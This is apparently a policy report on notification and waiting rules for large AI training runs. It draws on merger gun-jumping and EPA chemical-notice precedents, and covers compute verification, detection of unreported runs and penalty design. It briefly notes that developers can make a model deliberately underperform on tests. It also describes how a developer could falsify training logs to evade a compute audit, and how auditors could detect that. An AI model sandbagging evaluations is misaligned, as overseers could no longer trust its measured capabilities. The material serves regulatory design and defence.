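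The complaint concerns a July 2021 agreement by two sister oil producers, Verdun and XCL, to buy a third, EP Energy, for about $1.4 billion. The companies made the required filing, but their contract gave the buyers immediate control of much of EP's business. EP needed the buyers' approval for any operation expected to cost more than $250,000. On the afternoon of the signing, an EP executive asked XCL to confirm an instruction to "shut down all currently planned fracs until after the close", which meant EP would stop preparing new wells for production.

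EP resumed this work around 17 August, after the companies realised that the FTC would investigate. The stoppage still contributed to a shortage of oil for EP's customers that autumn, when US supplies were already tight. XCL employees dealt with those customers directly, and Verdun told EP to raise some of its prices. The companies amended the contract on 27 October, ending a violation that had lasted 94 days.

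They settled in January 2025 for $5.68 million, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FTC Secures $5.68M HSR Gun-Jumping Penalty from 2021 Deal*. The FTC called it the largest gun-jumping penalty in US history. The total was 0.4% of the purchase price, or about $60,000 for each day of the violation. The buyers and EP each paid half, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Gibson Dunn Discusses Record Gun-Jumping Penalty Secured by FTC* (2025).

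All three companies had filed, and the sale had not closed. Their violation was what they did while they waited, so a waiting rule for training would have to define which preparations a developer may make. Developers need small experiments to plan a large run, and under the Commission's guidelines such experiments may come first. But a developer could call the first tenth of its real run an experiment. A simple rule would allow experiments during the wait but forbid using any of the resulting weights in the notified model.

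The seller's share of the penalty also suggests a way to enforce a waiting period. When a developer rents its chips, the law could penalise both the developer and a cloud provider that knowingly supplied the run before the waiting period ended. This would not work for a developer that owns its chips, because there is no cloud provider to penalise.

### What a wait would cost

Epoch AI estimates that training time for the largest language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expects training runs to stop getting longer at around nine months, probably by 2027, because a developer in a very long run is stuck with ageing algorithms and chips.

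The limit on useful run length follows from how fast algorithms and hardware improve. Epoch estimates that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that the computation a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold, for a combined 4.05-fold improvement. If a run must end on a fixed date and uses the technology available when it starts, the value of its compute is proportional to T × 4.05^(−T), where T is its length in years. This value is highest at T = 1/ln 4.05 ≈ 0.715 years, or 8.6 months, which matches Epoch's central estimate (90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months).

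The same formula gives what a developer loses by waiting. The table is for a developer that keeps its finish date and so has to shorten the run. A developer that can update its plan during the wait starts later but with better algorithms and chips.

| Planned run | Wait | Effective compute lost, plan frozen | Effective compute lost, plan updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 30 days | 33% | 25% |
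| 90 days | 90 days | All of it | All of it |
| 261 days (8.6 months) | 30 days | 11% | 1% |
| 261 days (8.6 months) | 90 days | 34% | 8% |

A 30-day wait would therefore be almost no burden to a developer with a very long run if the filing let the developer change its plans. The last column is optimistic, since few developers can swap their chips in a month. The wait would be a much greater burden for short runs, including many of the runs just above the EU's threshold.

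Idle chips are another cost. At Heim and Koessler's price of $1.80 per chip-hour, 25,000 chips cost about $32 million for 30 days and $97 million for 90. But a developer can use the chips for experiments or to serve customers in the meantime. It can also file notice before the chips arrive, so even a 90-day wait may not delay a run planned three months ahead. Most of the cost falls on runs that a developer decides on at short notice.

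### Runs extended midway

Some developers will cross the EU's threshold without having planned to when they start training. Suppose a developer uses 10^23 FLOP a day and plans to stop after 80 days, at 8 × 10^24. On day 70 it decides to continue to day 120. It must file by day 84, two weeks after deciding, even though it won't cross the threshold until day 100.

A developer could avoid this early notice by never formally making the decision and instead extending the run a week at a time. Notice would then be due two weeks after the run crossed the threshold, when training might be nearly over. A drafter can prevent this by requiring notice at 80% of the threshold, unless the developer has already fixed a stopping point below the threshold.

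If the law also imposed a 30-day wait, it could let the run continue up to the threshold but not past it until the wait ended. A developer that filed on day 70 would finish its wait on day 100, just as the run reached the threshold. One that filed on day 95 would have to pause for 25 days. Pausing is technically easy, because developers regularly save copies of a model during training, but its cost would give them a good reason to file early.

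### Training without a clear start

The European Commission counts everything a provider builds from one large pre-training run as the same model, even if the provider sells it under a new name. In its answers to common questions, the Commission says it chose this approach for legal certainty, because nobody has yet found a good way to separate important modifications from minor ones.

Models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 don't have to comply with the EU AI Act until 2 August 2027. The Commission accepts that this grace period may also cover a new release if it descends from one of those models. Providers therefore have a reason to keep building on an old pre-training run, or to describe a new model as if it came from one. The Commission says it may need non-public technical details to tell whether a model really descends from an older one.

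The problem would become harder if developers trained a model continuously, updating the same weights with new data every week, because there would be no start date from which to count a deadline or waiting period. Reports on fixed dates, such as the quarterly reports Commerce proposed, would work better for this kind of training. Each report could state the compute added since the last one and the amount planned for the next six months. EU practice already includes repeat notices in one case. If the Commission accepts a provider's argument that its model poses no systemic risk, the provider must notify again when the facts behind that decision change substantially.

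### Months of use inside the company

In the months before release, a finished model can write its developer's software, run experiments and help train its successor. The state laws' deployment duties don't apply during this period, but EU rules cover some internal use. The Commission considers a model to be on the market if its internal use is essential to a product or service for others, or if that use affects the rights of people in the EU.

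An unreleased model that answers customers' complaints or screens job applicants would probably meet this test, but one that only writes research code for the next model might not. Andrš (2026) warns companies in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* not to assume that a model they keep in-house falls outside the Act.

A notice before training doesn't solve this problem, because it contains little information about what the model can do. A second notice, due before internal use, could include the results of dangerous-capability tests and describe the systems the model will be able to access. Chemical companies already file two notices, one before production and one shortly after it starts.

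Developers could delay the second notice by calling early use "testing", so the deadline should depend on access as well as purpose. For example, notice could be due before the model first works on anything other than its own training and evaluation or first gets access to the company's main network, whichever comes first.

### The case for and against making training wait

The main reason for making mergers wait is that two companies can merge in a day, and a court may then have to separate them. This reason is much weaker for training runs, which usually take weeks or months. If a developer stops a run halfway, it has a partly trained model that it can delete. A regulator that learns of a seven-month run two weeks after it starts still has more than six months to act, if the law lets it halt a run.

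Some protections have to be in place from the first day. A company with poor security should fix it before there are any weights to steal. A 29-day run, like the 10^25 example on 10,000 chips, could end before a regulator had finished its questions. Both sides may also find it harder to stop a run after the developer has spent tens of millions of dollars. A waiting period also rewards early filing, because it starts when the notice arrives. Without a waiting period, a developer has little reason to file before the last day allowed.

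However, a regulator would have little to review before training. Merging companies can supply sales figures and internal studies of their markets, but a developer can offer only a compute estimate and a forecast of test scores. Thirty days to review those documents would rarely change anyone's decision. A wait would also give developers another reason to split runs or stay just below the threshold, and it could put them behind competitors in countries that don't require one. At the rate of progress Epoch estimates, algorithms become about 31% more efficient in 90 days.

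These arguments favour requiring notice before training without making every developer wait. A regulator could still impose a 30-day wait on a developer that had filed late before or had failed a security review. A wait for everyone makes more sense before an open release, when the regulator has test results to study and the developer won't be able to undo the release.

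## What the filing shows and what a regulator can check

A reviewer starts with the company's description of the activity, then adds any information the agency can legally demand. The EPA works mostly from a technical description and its own predictions, while the merger agencies read documents that executives wrote for one another. The EU's notice for AI models contains little more than one number and an account of how the provider reached it.

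### Chemical notices without test data

A premanufacture notice gives the chemical's structure, impurities and byproducts, along with the intended uses and the amount the company expects to make. It also covers how many workers will handle the substance and how much of it will reach the air, water or landfill. Companies must attach the safety data they already have. Congress didn't require them to run any tests, so a company that has never tested its chemical can file a complete notice.

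This gives companies a reason not to test. A company that finds liver damage in rats has to submit the result, but it would have nothing to submit if it had never run the test. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported the EPA's estimate that about 15% of notices included health or safety test data. That figure predates a 2016 law that made it easier for the EPA to order tests, but the law didn't set a standard package of tests. The EU's chemicals law, REACH, does set one, and the list of required tests grows with the tonnage of the chemical.

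When data are missing, EPA reviewers predict the hazard. They look for a tested molecule with a similar structure, called an analogue, and assume that the new chemical is about as toxic. They estimate exposure from the planned volume and how workers will handle the substance, often with a model. Then they divide the analogue dose that did not harm animals by the dose a worker is likely to absorb.

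Suppose rats showed no effect from the analogue at 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, and a worker would absorb 0.2 milligrams per kilogram a day. The margin is the first dose divided by the second, or 250. A common minimum is 100, which allows a factor of ten for differences between rats and people and another ten for differences among people, so this chemical would pass. If the worker absorbed 1 milligram per kilogram a day, the margin would be 50, and the EPA would probably require protective equipment or more tests.

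The method is quick and needs no new animal studies, but similar molecules can behave very differently. Methanol has one fewer carbon atom than ethanol, the alcohol in wine, and a small glass of it can blind or kill. A manufacturer interviewed for GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025) also said the EPA wouldn't disclose which similar chemicals it had used for comparison, so the company couldn't judge whether they were appropriate.

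### The EPA's missed deadlines

The EPA's review has 13 steps, and the 90-day review period starts only once staff confirm that the notice is complete. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) found that among reviews completed from 2017 to 2022, the agency typically finished less than 10% within 90 days. Before the 2016 amendments, it made a formal finding on only about 20% of notices. The amendments required one for every notice, but the EPA's budget requests for the programme stayed roughly level until fiscal year 2023.

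The EPA told GAO that a shortage of staff and money was the main reason for the delays. Its March 2021 assessment of which specialists it lacked was out of date by the time of the audit. Congress had let the agency charge fees to cover up to 25% of its costs, but under its 2018 fee rule the EPA collected about 13% of a baseline that it called artificially low.

In fiscal year 2024 the EPA received only 192 notices and 242 requests for exemptions, fewer than two filings per working day. But each notice needs chemists, toxicologists and engineers in turn, so a shortage in one speciality delays the rest of the review. Of the 19 manufacturers that GAO interviewed for its 2025 report, 16 complained of delays. The EPA had drafted a strategic plan the summer before but had not identified the resources needed to carry it out.

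Chemical companies have to wait after filing, so they notice when the EPA is short of staff, and they complain to Congress. An AI developer that can start training on the day it files loses nothing if nobody reads the notice. A rule that doesn't impose a wait could instead require the regulator to publish how many notices it received and how many it reviewed.

### What merging companies hand over

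Merging companies describe the deal on a standard form and attach the contract, their accounts, their revenue by industry and their earlier acquisitions in industries where they overlap. They must also attach any studies and presentations about the deal that officers or directors received, if these discuss competitors, market shares or possible growth.

These internal documents are often the best evidence in the filing, because their writers were trying to inform the board. A slide predicting higher prices after the merger is much more useful to an investigator than an industry code. Lawyers therefore warn executives early about what they put in writing, but a board about to spend a billion dollars still needs a frank analysis.

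A second request covers much more, including emails, pricing data and customer contracts, and the agencies often question executives under oath. Companies often take months to comply and may hand over hundreds of thousands of documents. The agencies can read this much because they send second requests in only a small share of deals.

In February 2025 the FTC began to require every filer to explain why it wanted the deal, describe where the parties' products competed, and add documents from the person leading the deal team. The FTC estimated that the average filing would take 68 more hours to prepare. Business groups sued, arguing that the agency had exceeded its authority and hadn't justified the burden.

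A federal judge in Texas agreed with them on 12 February 2026. Axinn's *District Court Vacates the FTC's Expansion of HSR Reporting Requirements* quotes his finding that the rule "significantly expands the amount of documentary material and information" companies must supply. The FTC appealed, and an appeals court briefly suspended the ruling. On 19 March the court refused to extend the suspension, without deciding the appeal itself, and the FTC went back to the old form, according to Katten's *FTC Reverts to Prior HSR Form After Fifth Circuit Denies Stay*.

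An AI notification statute should list what a notice must contain or state plainly that the agency may add to the list, because a court may strike down a longer form that the agency writes on its own. The rule should also require the developer to attach the plan its leadership approved when it committed chips to the run. The developer needs this plan anyway, and it probably gives the budget, the expected compute and the abilities the developer hopes for.

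### What the AI Office receives

In the EU notice, the provider must show that the model meets or will meet the compute condition. Erben and colleagues recommend that providers supply enough detail for the regulator to repeat the calculation: the chips assigned to each stage, the share of peak speed seen in smaller trial runs, the shortest and longest planned duration, and assumptions such as how often chips will fail. They cite Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models as an example of the right level of detail, although the paper does not give full information on Meta's data and the dates of its runs.

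They also mention a cheap test of whether a provider understands what it is building. The provider predicts the new model's test scores from its smaller runs, and the regulator compares the predictions with the results. A provider whose predictions are badly wrong may face extra requirements. This resembles the EPA's use of analogues, except that the predictions can be checked in a few months.

The model's documentation may be more useful than the notice. Providers of general-purpose models must record the training compute, the training time, the model's design and its known or estimated energy use, and give these records to the AI Office on request. Because this duty starts far below 10^25 FLOP, the Commission can demand the compute figure even when a provider says its model stayed under the threshold. That provider won't have filed a notice, so without these records the regulator would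 have nothing to check.

But under the Act's exemption for open models, a company could publish a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, say that it used 9 × 10^24, and have no file for the AI Office to inspect. Requiring open developers to keep a one-page compute record would close this gap with almost no added burden. The three state laws require no equivalent record for models below their own threshold.

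Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information from providers and evaluate their models. It can run an evaluation when a provider's answers are insufficient or when it needs to investigate a systemic risk, and it can appoint outside experts to help. The provider may have to give access to the model through an API or to the source code. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" a first tool of choice and reserves the formal powers for cases where dialogue isn't enough.

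The Commission planned for about 140 staff when it set up the AI Office in 2024, and in 2025 it reported more than 125. Many of them fund research, help companies adopt AI or work on other parts of the Act, so far fewer can examine a large model. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 32 new models will pass the threshold in 2026. That is a sixth of the EPA's yearly notices, but each model also brings continuing duties that somebody has to supervise.

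### California's confidential summaries

Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from using their models internally. According to the Assembly committee's *SB53 APCP Analysis* (2025), legislators substituted these summaries for an earlier version of the bill's requirement to make the assessments public. They also exempted false or misleading statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances.

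Confidentiality lets a developer describe a weakness without telling attackers about it. But it also keeps rivals, academics and former employees from spotting errors, so the office has to do all the checking itself. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group, warns that without a robust requirement for outside verification, the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

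The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* is more hopeful about the same design, in which companies choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies verify the companies' claims. It recommends that California strengthen the organisations that evaluate models, since officials can't verify much alone. Government and companies recruit from the same small group of experts. For example, Michael Chen and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-wrote the report, and Chen has since joined the Office of Emergency Services while Cuéllar has joined Anthropic.

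### Ways to check a declared compute figure

Nobody can determine a model's training compute from its weights. The weights show how many parameters the model has, but not how many tokens the developer processed, and training on the same text twice doesn't change the number of parameters. The evidence of training compute is in the developer's own records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the revoked US order and the UK's voluntary arrangements all relied on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical way to confirm them.

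| Check | Who holds the evidence | What it can confirm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two estimates | Developer | That chip use and data size agree | Honest estimates can differ twofold |
| Energy use | Electricity supplier or data centre | Roughly how many chips ran, and for how long | Other work on the same chips uses power too |
| Cloud bills | Cloud company | The most a customer could have used | No outside bill if the developer owns its chips |
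| Counters on the chips | Developer | Operations performed | The owner may be able to alter them |
| Partial re-running | Developer, then the auditor | That the logged training produced the weights | Needs the data, code and weights |

The easiest check is to compare the hardware estimate with the model estimate. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so a developer that used 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP and declared 9 × 10^24 might go undetected. A regulator should start asking questions well before the gap reaches a factor of ten. A more serious problem is that the developer supplies both sets of figures, and a determined one can falsify them together.

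Energy use is harder to falsify because a supplier measures it. The 90-day run on 25,000 chips from the earlier example used 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling, the run needs 25,000 × 1.4 × 2,160 hours, or about 76 million kilowatt-hours. A developer that declared 9 × 10^24 FLOP would have to explain why it used more than eight times the electricity needed for that much computation.

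The developer could answer that the chips were serving customers. Ansari notes that electricity data alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, and that no published study measures how often such a test gives false alarms. Electricity data also doesn't show what share of peak speed the chips reached, so the same electricity use could fit computing totals that differ threefold.

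Cloud bills put an upper limit on a customer's computation, so they are most useful for clearing a developer. Suppose a customer rented 10,000 chips for ten days. Even at 10^15 operations per second each, the chips could have done only 8.6 × 10^24 operations, so no run under that contract could have exceeded the EU threshold. If the limit is above the threshold, the regulator needs to know what the chips were doing. Software that recognises training from power and network patterns has reached 95% accuracy, but Ansari points out that nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

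Erben and colleagues think cloud companies already collect much of the necessary data, and that the harder problem is legal. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need foreign cooperation. Erben and colleagues suggest letting developers volunteer their cloud records as proof. That would help honest customers of independent cloud companies, but the records would prove less for a developer such as Google, which runs its own cloud.

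Chips could also count their own operations. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for this, but they were built for finding faults, and the chip's firmware can access them. Engineers have proposed tamper-resistant versions. One design would add 10,000 small security circuits of under 40,000 transistors each, which is at most 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment. If development started in April 2026, wide deployment would come in late 2031 at the earliest.

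### Re-running part of the training

An auditor can check a training log by repeating a sample of the work. The auditor picks two consecutive copies of the weights that the developer saved during training, starts from the first, trains on the data the log lists for that interval, and sees whether the result matches the second. If the developer used more data than it declared, the weights won't match. Chips working in parallel don't always add numbers in the same order, so the auditor has to allow for small differences.

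A developer that used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP but wants to declare 9.5 × 10^24 has to leave out about 21% of the compute. If it does this by falsifying 210 of the 1,000 intervals in its log, an auditor who reruns 14 random intervals has a 1 − 0.79^14 chance of finding a false one, or about 96%. Rerunning them takes 1.4% of the original compute, which costs roughly $120,000 at Heim and Koessler's price.

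A developer trying to avoid detection would concentrate the omission in one place. It could do the first 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP in secret and present the resulting weights as the random starting point. Only the start of the log would then be false, and a random sample would almost certainly miss it, so the auditor should always check the start. A short program generates random weights from a number called a seed, so the auditor can generate them again and compare them with the weights the developer presented.

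This is the most convincing check, but also the most intrusive, because the auditor needs the developer's data, code and weights. It could run on an isolated machine at the developer's site. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed a fuller scheme that would combine chip logs, regular inspections and tracking of chip sales, but Erben and colleagues say the technology isn't available yet. A drafter can still require developers to keep the seed, the intermediate weights and the data log for a year or two, so that an auditor can repeat the training.

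### A proposal to audit every workload

Auditors could also examine everything a company's chips do. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), published on 17 November, sets out a plan for this. The plan is meant to verify a slowdown in AI development, so its main question is what share of a company's computation goes into making AI more capable.

Each company would log every job's owner, chip type, running time, code and data. It would sort the jobs into categories such as serving customers, capabilities research and idle time, and perhaps publish the totals every two weeks. A third-party auditor would check the result. The company would also describe about 30 projects it had classed as unrelated to capabilities, chosen at random in proportion to the computation they used. If 10% of the computation in that category were mislabelled, the sample would have about a 96% chance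 of including at least one mislabelled project.

Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method couldn't withstand companies trying to cheat. They estimate that with extra measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even if companies did try. Nobody has tested this at a company. In a blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) write that they aren't very confident in any given detail.

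An error of 6% is good for a company's total but may be too large for a notification threshold. A company that runs 100,000 H100-class chips for a year at 40% of peak performs about 1.3 × 10^27 operations. If the 6% applies to that total, it amounts to 7.6 × 10^25, enough for seven separate runs at the EU threshold. The log would be more useful for a threshold than the published totals if each training entry also recorded which weights the job started from and which it produced. An auditor could then add up the compute behind any model, but Dean and Larsen's list of required fields doesn't include this information.

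In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) separates two jobs for the auditor. The first is to confirm that the chips the auditor can see were used as the company says. The second is to confirm that the company has no chips elsewhere, which requires different tools because no log covers them.

### Judging the risk

All these checks establish how much computation a developer used, and so whether it had to file a notice. An accountant with some technical training could learn to do most of them. Assessing whether the model is dangerous is a separate task that requires people who can elicit its capabilities.

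The methods for judging risk are less mature. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Developers can also deliberately make a model do badly on tests, so reviewers need to see the tests themselves and sometimes run their own.

California is trying to build a supply of such reviewers. On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed one law that sets up a framework for independent organisations to verify AI models and another that creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). The state is to certify the verifiers by 2028. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that AI auditors need access to confidential company information, as financial auditors do,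 because public disclosures leave out much of what matters.

Someone also has to pay for these reviews. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of tokens, with credits supplied by OpenAI. The federal government's own evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has a budget of $15 million, which the Third Way think tank paper *Check Before Launch* describes as too small for assessing models reliably. If reviewing each of the 32 models forecast for 2026 cost as much in tokens as that investigation, the tokens alone would cost about $12.8 million.

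A filing fee paid to the regulator would be better than credits paid to the investigator, because the developer couldn't threaten to withhold it from a critical reviewer. Merging companies already pay such a fee, which rises with the value of the deal to more than $2 million. An AI fee should likewise rise with training compute, because a flat $400,000 would add almost 6% to the cost of a $7 million run but very little to the largest ones.

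## Finding unreported training runs and setting penalties

When a company doesn't report a training run, the regulator has no compute figure to check and has to learn about the run some other way. The penalty also has to be large enough that companies would rather file than risk being caught. Merger and chemical regulators have faced both problems since the 1970s.

### How missing merger and chemical notices come to light

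US merger agencies look for unreported deals in newspapers and trade publications. Competitors, customers and suppliers also tip them off, according to the FTC's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*, and some companies report themselves. That year the agencies received 31 late filings for deals that had already closed, compared with 2,006 reported transactions, but nobody knows how many unreported deals they missed.

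A company that discovers it missed a filing has to submit it, pay the fee and send a letter of explanation signed by a company official, according to FTC guidance. The agencies generally don't seek a penalty for an inadvertent violation if the company corrects it promptly and hasn't broken the rules before. This leniency leads companies to report violations the agencies might never have found.

Deliberate avoidance is harder to find. In July 2024 Edwards Lifesciences, a heart-valve maker, bought JC Medical from Genesis MedTech for $115 million, when the merger filing threshold was $119.5 million. Davis Polk's *FTC secures record-breaking fines for failure to file HSR* describes the government's allegations that Genesis thought the business was worth $125 million to $150 million, that Edwards made up the difference by also buying $25 million of non-voting shares in Genesis, and that Edwards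 later described staying below the threshold as "Intentional".

Two days after the purchase, Edwards announced a deal for JenaValve, JC Medical's only competitor. The FTC discovered the failure to file while investigating a separate deal, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) obtains record US$12 million penalty*. Edwards and Genesis settled in July 2026 for $12 million without admitting wrongdoing. A notice for an AI model could similarly expose an earlier unreported run if the developer had to list every model in the new model's lineage.

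The EPA also relies on inspections. In 2022 its inspectors found that Cytonix, a chemical company, might have failed to file for a substance it had developed to replace an older PFAS, the National Law Review reports. Cytonix said it had mistakenly believed the substance was already on the inventory, and the case was not settled until 2025. An inspector can compare the chemicals in a factory with the public inventory, but there is no such list of training runs, and most evidence of a run is in files the developer controls.

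### What could reveal an unreported training run

An unreported run could come from a well-known developer that leaves it out of its filings, or from an organisation with computers the regulator doesn't know about. Most research on detection deals with hidden computers, because it was written with international agreements to ban large runs in mind. For a notification rule, the well-known developer is the more likely problem. Its data centres are easy to find, but the regulator still needs to know what ran in them.

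| Source | What it can show | What it can't show | Legal power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers | How many chips a customer used, and for how long | What the chips computed; use of other clouds | A duty to identify and report large customers |
| Chip sales records | Who owns enough chips for a large run | Whether a run happened; smuggled chips | A register of sales and transfers |
| Satellite images and power data | Where large data centres are | What the chips computed | Access to electricity suppliers' records |
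| Staff | The run's size and purpose, and whether managers hid it | Work the person knew nothing about | Protection and rewards for reporting a missing notice |
| Unexplained capability | That a released model is stronger than its declared compute suggests | Whether extra compute or better methods explain it | Power to demand compute records, which the EU has |

Cloud providers already record each customer's chip use for billing, so they could report large customers cheaply. The EU AI Office can demand information from model providers, but it would need a new law to demand records directly from cloud companies, chip sellers or electricity suppliers. A US state attorney general can usually demand records once an investigation has begun, but that doesn't help find the first sign of a violation.

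Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for monitoring AI hardware under international agreements. Seven include a register of chip locations, but only two would require cloud providers to check who their customers are. Chip records are a good starting point because so few companies make advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch's finding that public information links 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips (78%) to their owners. Some of the rest may be hard to trace, and Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that smuggled chips may leave no formal records.

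Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, because of their large cooling equipment. Smaller ones are much harder to tell from ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10-megawatt figure rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. In electricity records, a data centre shows up as a heavy load that hardly varies between day and night. Cryptocurrency mines have the same pattern, and US officials have identified 137 such mines.

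Employees can provide the best evidence because they know what a run was for and why managers divided it into stages. California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing staff who report serious catastrophic risks or violations of the act, according to O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025). Large developers must also let staff report concerns anonymously inside the company. But the act doesn't require developers to give notice of training runs, so failing to do so isn't a violation employees could report. A notification law should explicitly protect people who report a missing notice.

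Unexplained capability is the weakest evidence. Suppose a developer declares 8 × 10^24 FLOP and releases a model that performs like others trained with 5 × 10^25, about six times as much. Heim and Koessler cite studies in which improvements made after pre-training had the same effect as 5 to 20 times more compute, so the declaration could be accurate. The gap is still a good reason to ask for the developer's records. This method can't detect a model that the developer only uses internally.

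### Training spread over many small sites

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) finds in a simulation that a determined developer could train a very large model across many small sites, though at a much higher cost than in one data centre. The finding is considerably uncertain at the largest scale.

A chip register still works well against such a developer because dispersed training is inefficient and needs more chips in total. Buying them also leaves invoices and bank transfers that auditors can follow, at least for private companies in market economies. Rahman rates a register as highly effective against private developers and moderately effective against governments, if the chips can also confirm their location. Today's chips can't do this, and many can't be updated to do it, so the rating describes a future system.

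People who work on the run also remain a good source of information, since any of them could report it. A dispersed project needs more staff than a single data centre because someone has to buy, install and repair the equipment at every site. Rahman also recommends short-notice inspections, because evidence from one site can lead to the others. Monitoring internet traffic is much less useful, since most of it is encrypted and the amount and pattern of data are easy to disguise.

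Rahman studied developers trying to escape strict limits on training. Few developers would go to that much trouble to avoid notifying a regulator, and a regulator can tolerate more missed runs under a notification rule than under a ban. Regulators should therefore invest first in chip records and protection for staff, which also help catch a developer that omits one ordinary run from its filings.

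### What a missed notice can cost

The maximum penalty for a merger violation is $53,088 a day, according to the eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts*, so a company would pay at most about $19.4 million for a violation that lasts a year. The government normally raises such penalties for inflation every January. It skipped 2026 because a shutdown had prevented statisticians from producing the October 2025 price data, according to OMB's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* (2026).

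Penalties under the chemicals law are similar, at up to $49,772 a day for each violation (Crowell & Moring's *Yes, Inflation Affects Everything*), or about $18.2 million for a violation that lasts a year. Actual payments can be far lower. In June 2026 the agribusiness company Wilbur-Ellis agreed to pay $630,737 for several violations, including making an unreported new chemical at least 29 times (EPA, 2026).

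Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, but only from large frontier developers, according to O'Melveny. A laboratory with little revenue has some duties under SB 53 but doesn't face this penalty.

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to the securities filing described in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). SB 53's maximum penalty is about 0.006% of that.

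### When avoidance pays

Suppose p is the chance of being caught, F is the fine, and C is what the company saves by not filing, including the cost of any delay. If the company cares only about money, avoidance pays when

p × F < C.

Filing becomes the cheaper choice once the chance of detection exceeds C divided by F. If a company can start training as soon as it files, C might be only the cost of the paperwork. The Commerce Department's 2024 estimate for its planned quarterly reports works out to about 333 hours a year per company, or $67,000 at $200 an hour. If the company also has to wait 30 days, C might include the $32 million cost of leaving 25,000 chips idle.

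The table shows the maximum penalty under each law for a developer that fails to report a run for a year, assuming a yearly turnover of $68 billion. That is four times the quarterly revenue that Fortune reports for Anthropic.

| Penalty rule | Maximum fine | Chance of detection needed if filing costs $67,000 | Chance needed if delay costs $32 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger rate | $19.4 million | 0.3% | No chance is high enough |
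| Chemical rate | $18.2 million | 0.4% | No chance is high enough |
| EU AI Act | $2.04 billion | 0.003% | 1.6% |
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 6.7% | No chance is high enough |

Where no chance of detection is high enough, the fine is smaller than the cost of waiting, even if the regulator catches every violation. A weak fine may therefore be enough to make developers file a simple form, but not to make them wait. In the EU, filing involves no wait, but C includes the cost of the continuing duties that come with crossing the threshold.

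These percentages are too low for most real cases because regulators rarely collect the maximum penalty. Davis Polk calculates that Edwards and Genesis could have owed more than $38 million, over three times what they paid. A developer that expected to pay a third of the maximum would need to face three times the chance of detection shown in the table.

The merger case also shows how much delay matters. Honigman's *New 2026 HSR Thresholds to Take Effect Mid-February* lists a filing fee of $35,000 for a $150 million deal, but the government alleged that Edwards was concerned about delay. If a company expects regulators to block its plans, C includes everything it hoped to gain from them. Fines are therefore a weaker deterrent in the cases where a review would matter most, unless the regulator can also stop the activity.

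### Penalties that keep up with the company

A daily fine gives a company a reason to come forward early, because the total grows with each day of delay. Fines for separate violations can also add up. The private equity firm KKR faces a maximum of more than $650 million in a pending merger case, in which the Justice Department alleges that it altered or withheld documents and sometimes didn't file at all. But a fixed daily rate matters little to the largest developers. A drafter could instead set the fine at 1% of the training run's estimated cost for each day the notice is late. At Heim and Koessler's prices, that would be $70,000 a day for a run of 10^25 FLOP and $7 million a day for 10^27.

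A maximum fine set as a share of the previous year's turnover grows with the company, but it has the same weaknesses as the states' revenue test, because it is small for a laboratory with few sales and lags behind fast growth. The law could set the maximum at a share of turnover or a multiple of the run's cost, whichever is higher.

The fine should also exceed what the company gained. EPA's *Interim Consolidated Enforcement Response and Penalty Policy* (2025) lists the economic benefit of noncompliance among the factors that can adjust a penalty. Recovering that benefit isn't enough to deter companies if the regulator misses most violations. If avoiding a wait saved $32 million and the chance of detection was 25%, the fine would have to be at least $128 million.

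Under personal certification, a named executive would sign a statement every quarter that the company had reported every run above the threshold, and would face a personal penalty for knowingly signing a false one. Most executives would first ask their engineering managers to confirm the list in writing, which would create records and witnesses. Merger law also penalises false certification, but the company may pay the penalty instead of an executive. Amedisys, a home health company, paid $1.1 million to settle a Justice Department claim that it had falsely certified that it had fully answered requests for documents.

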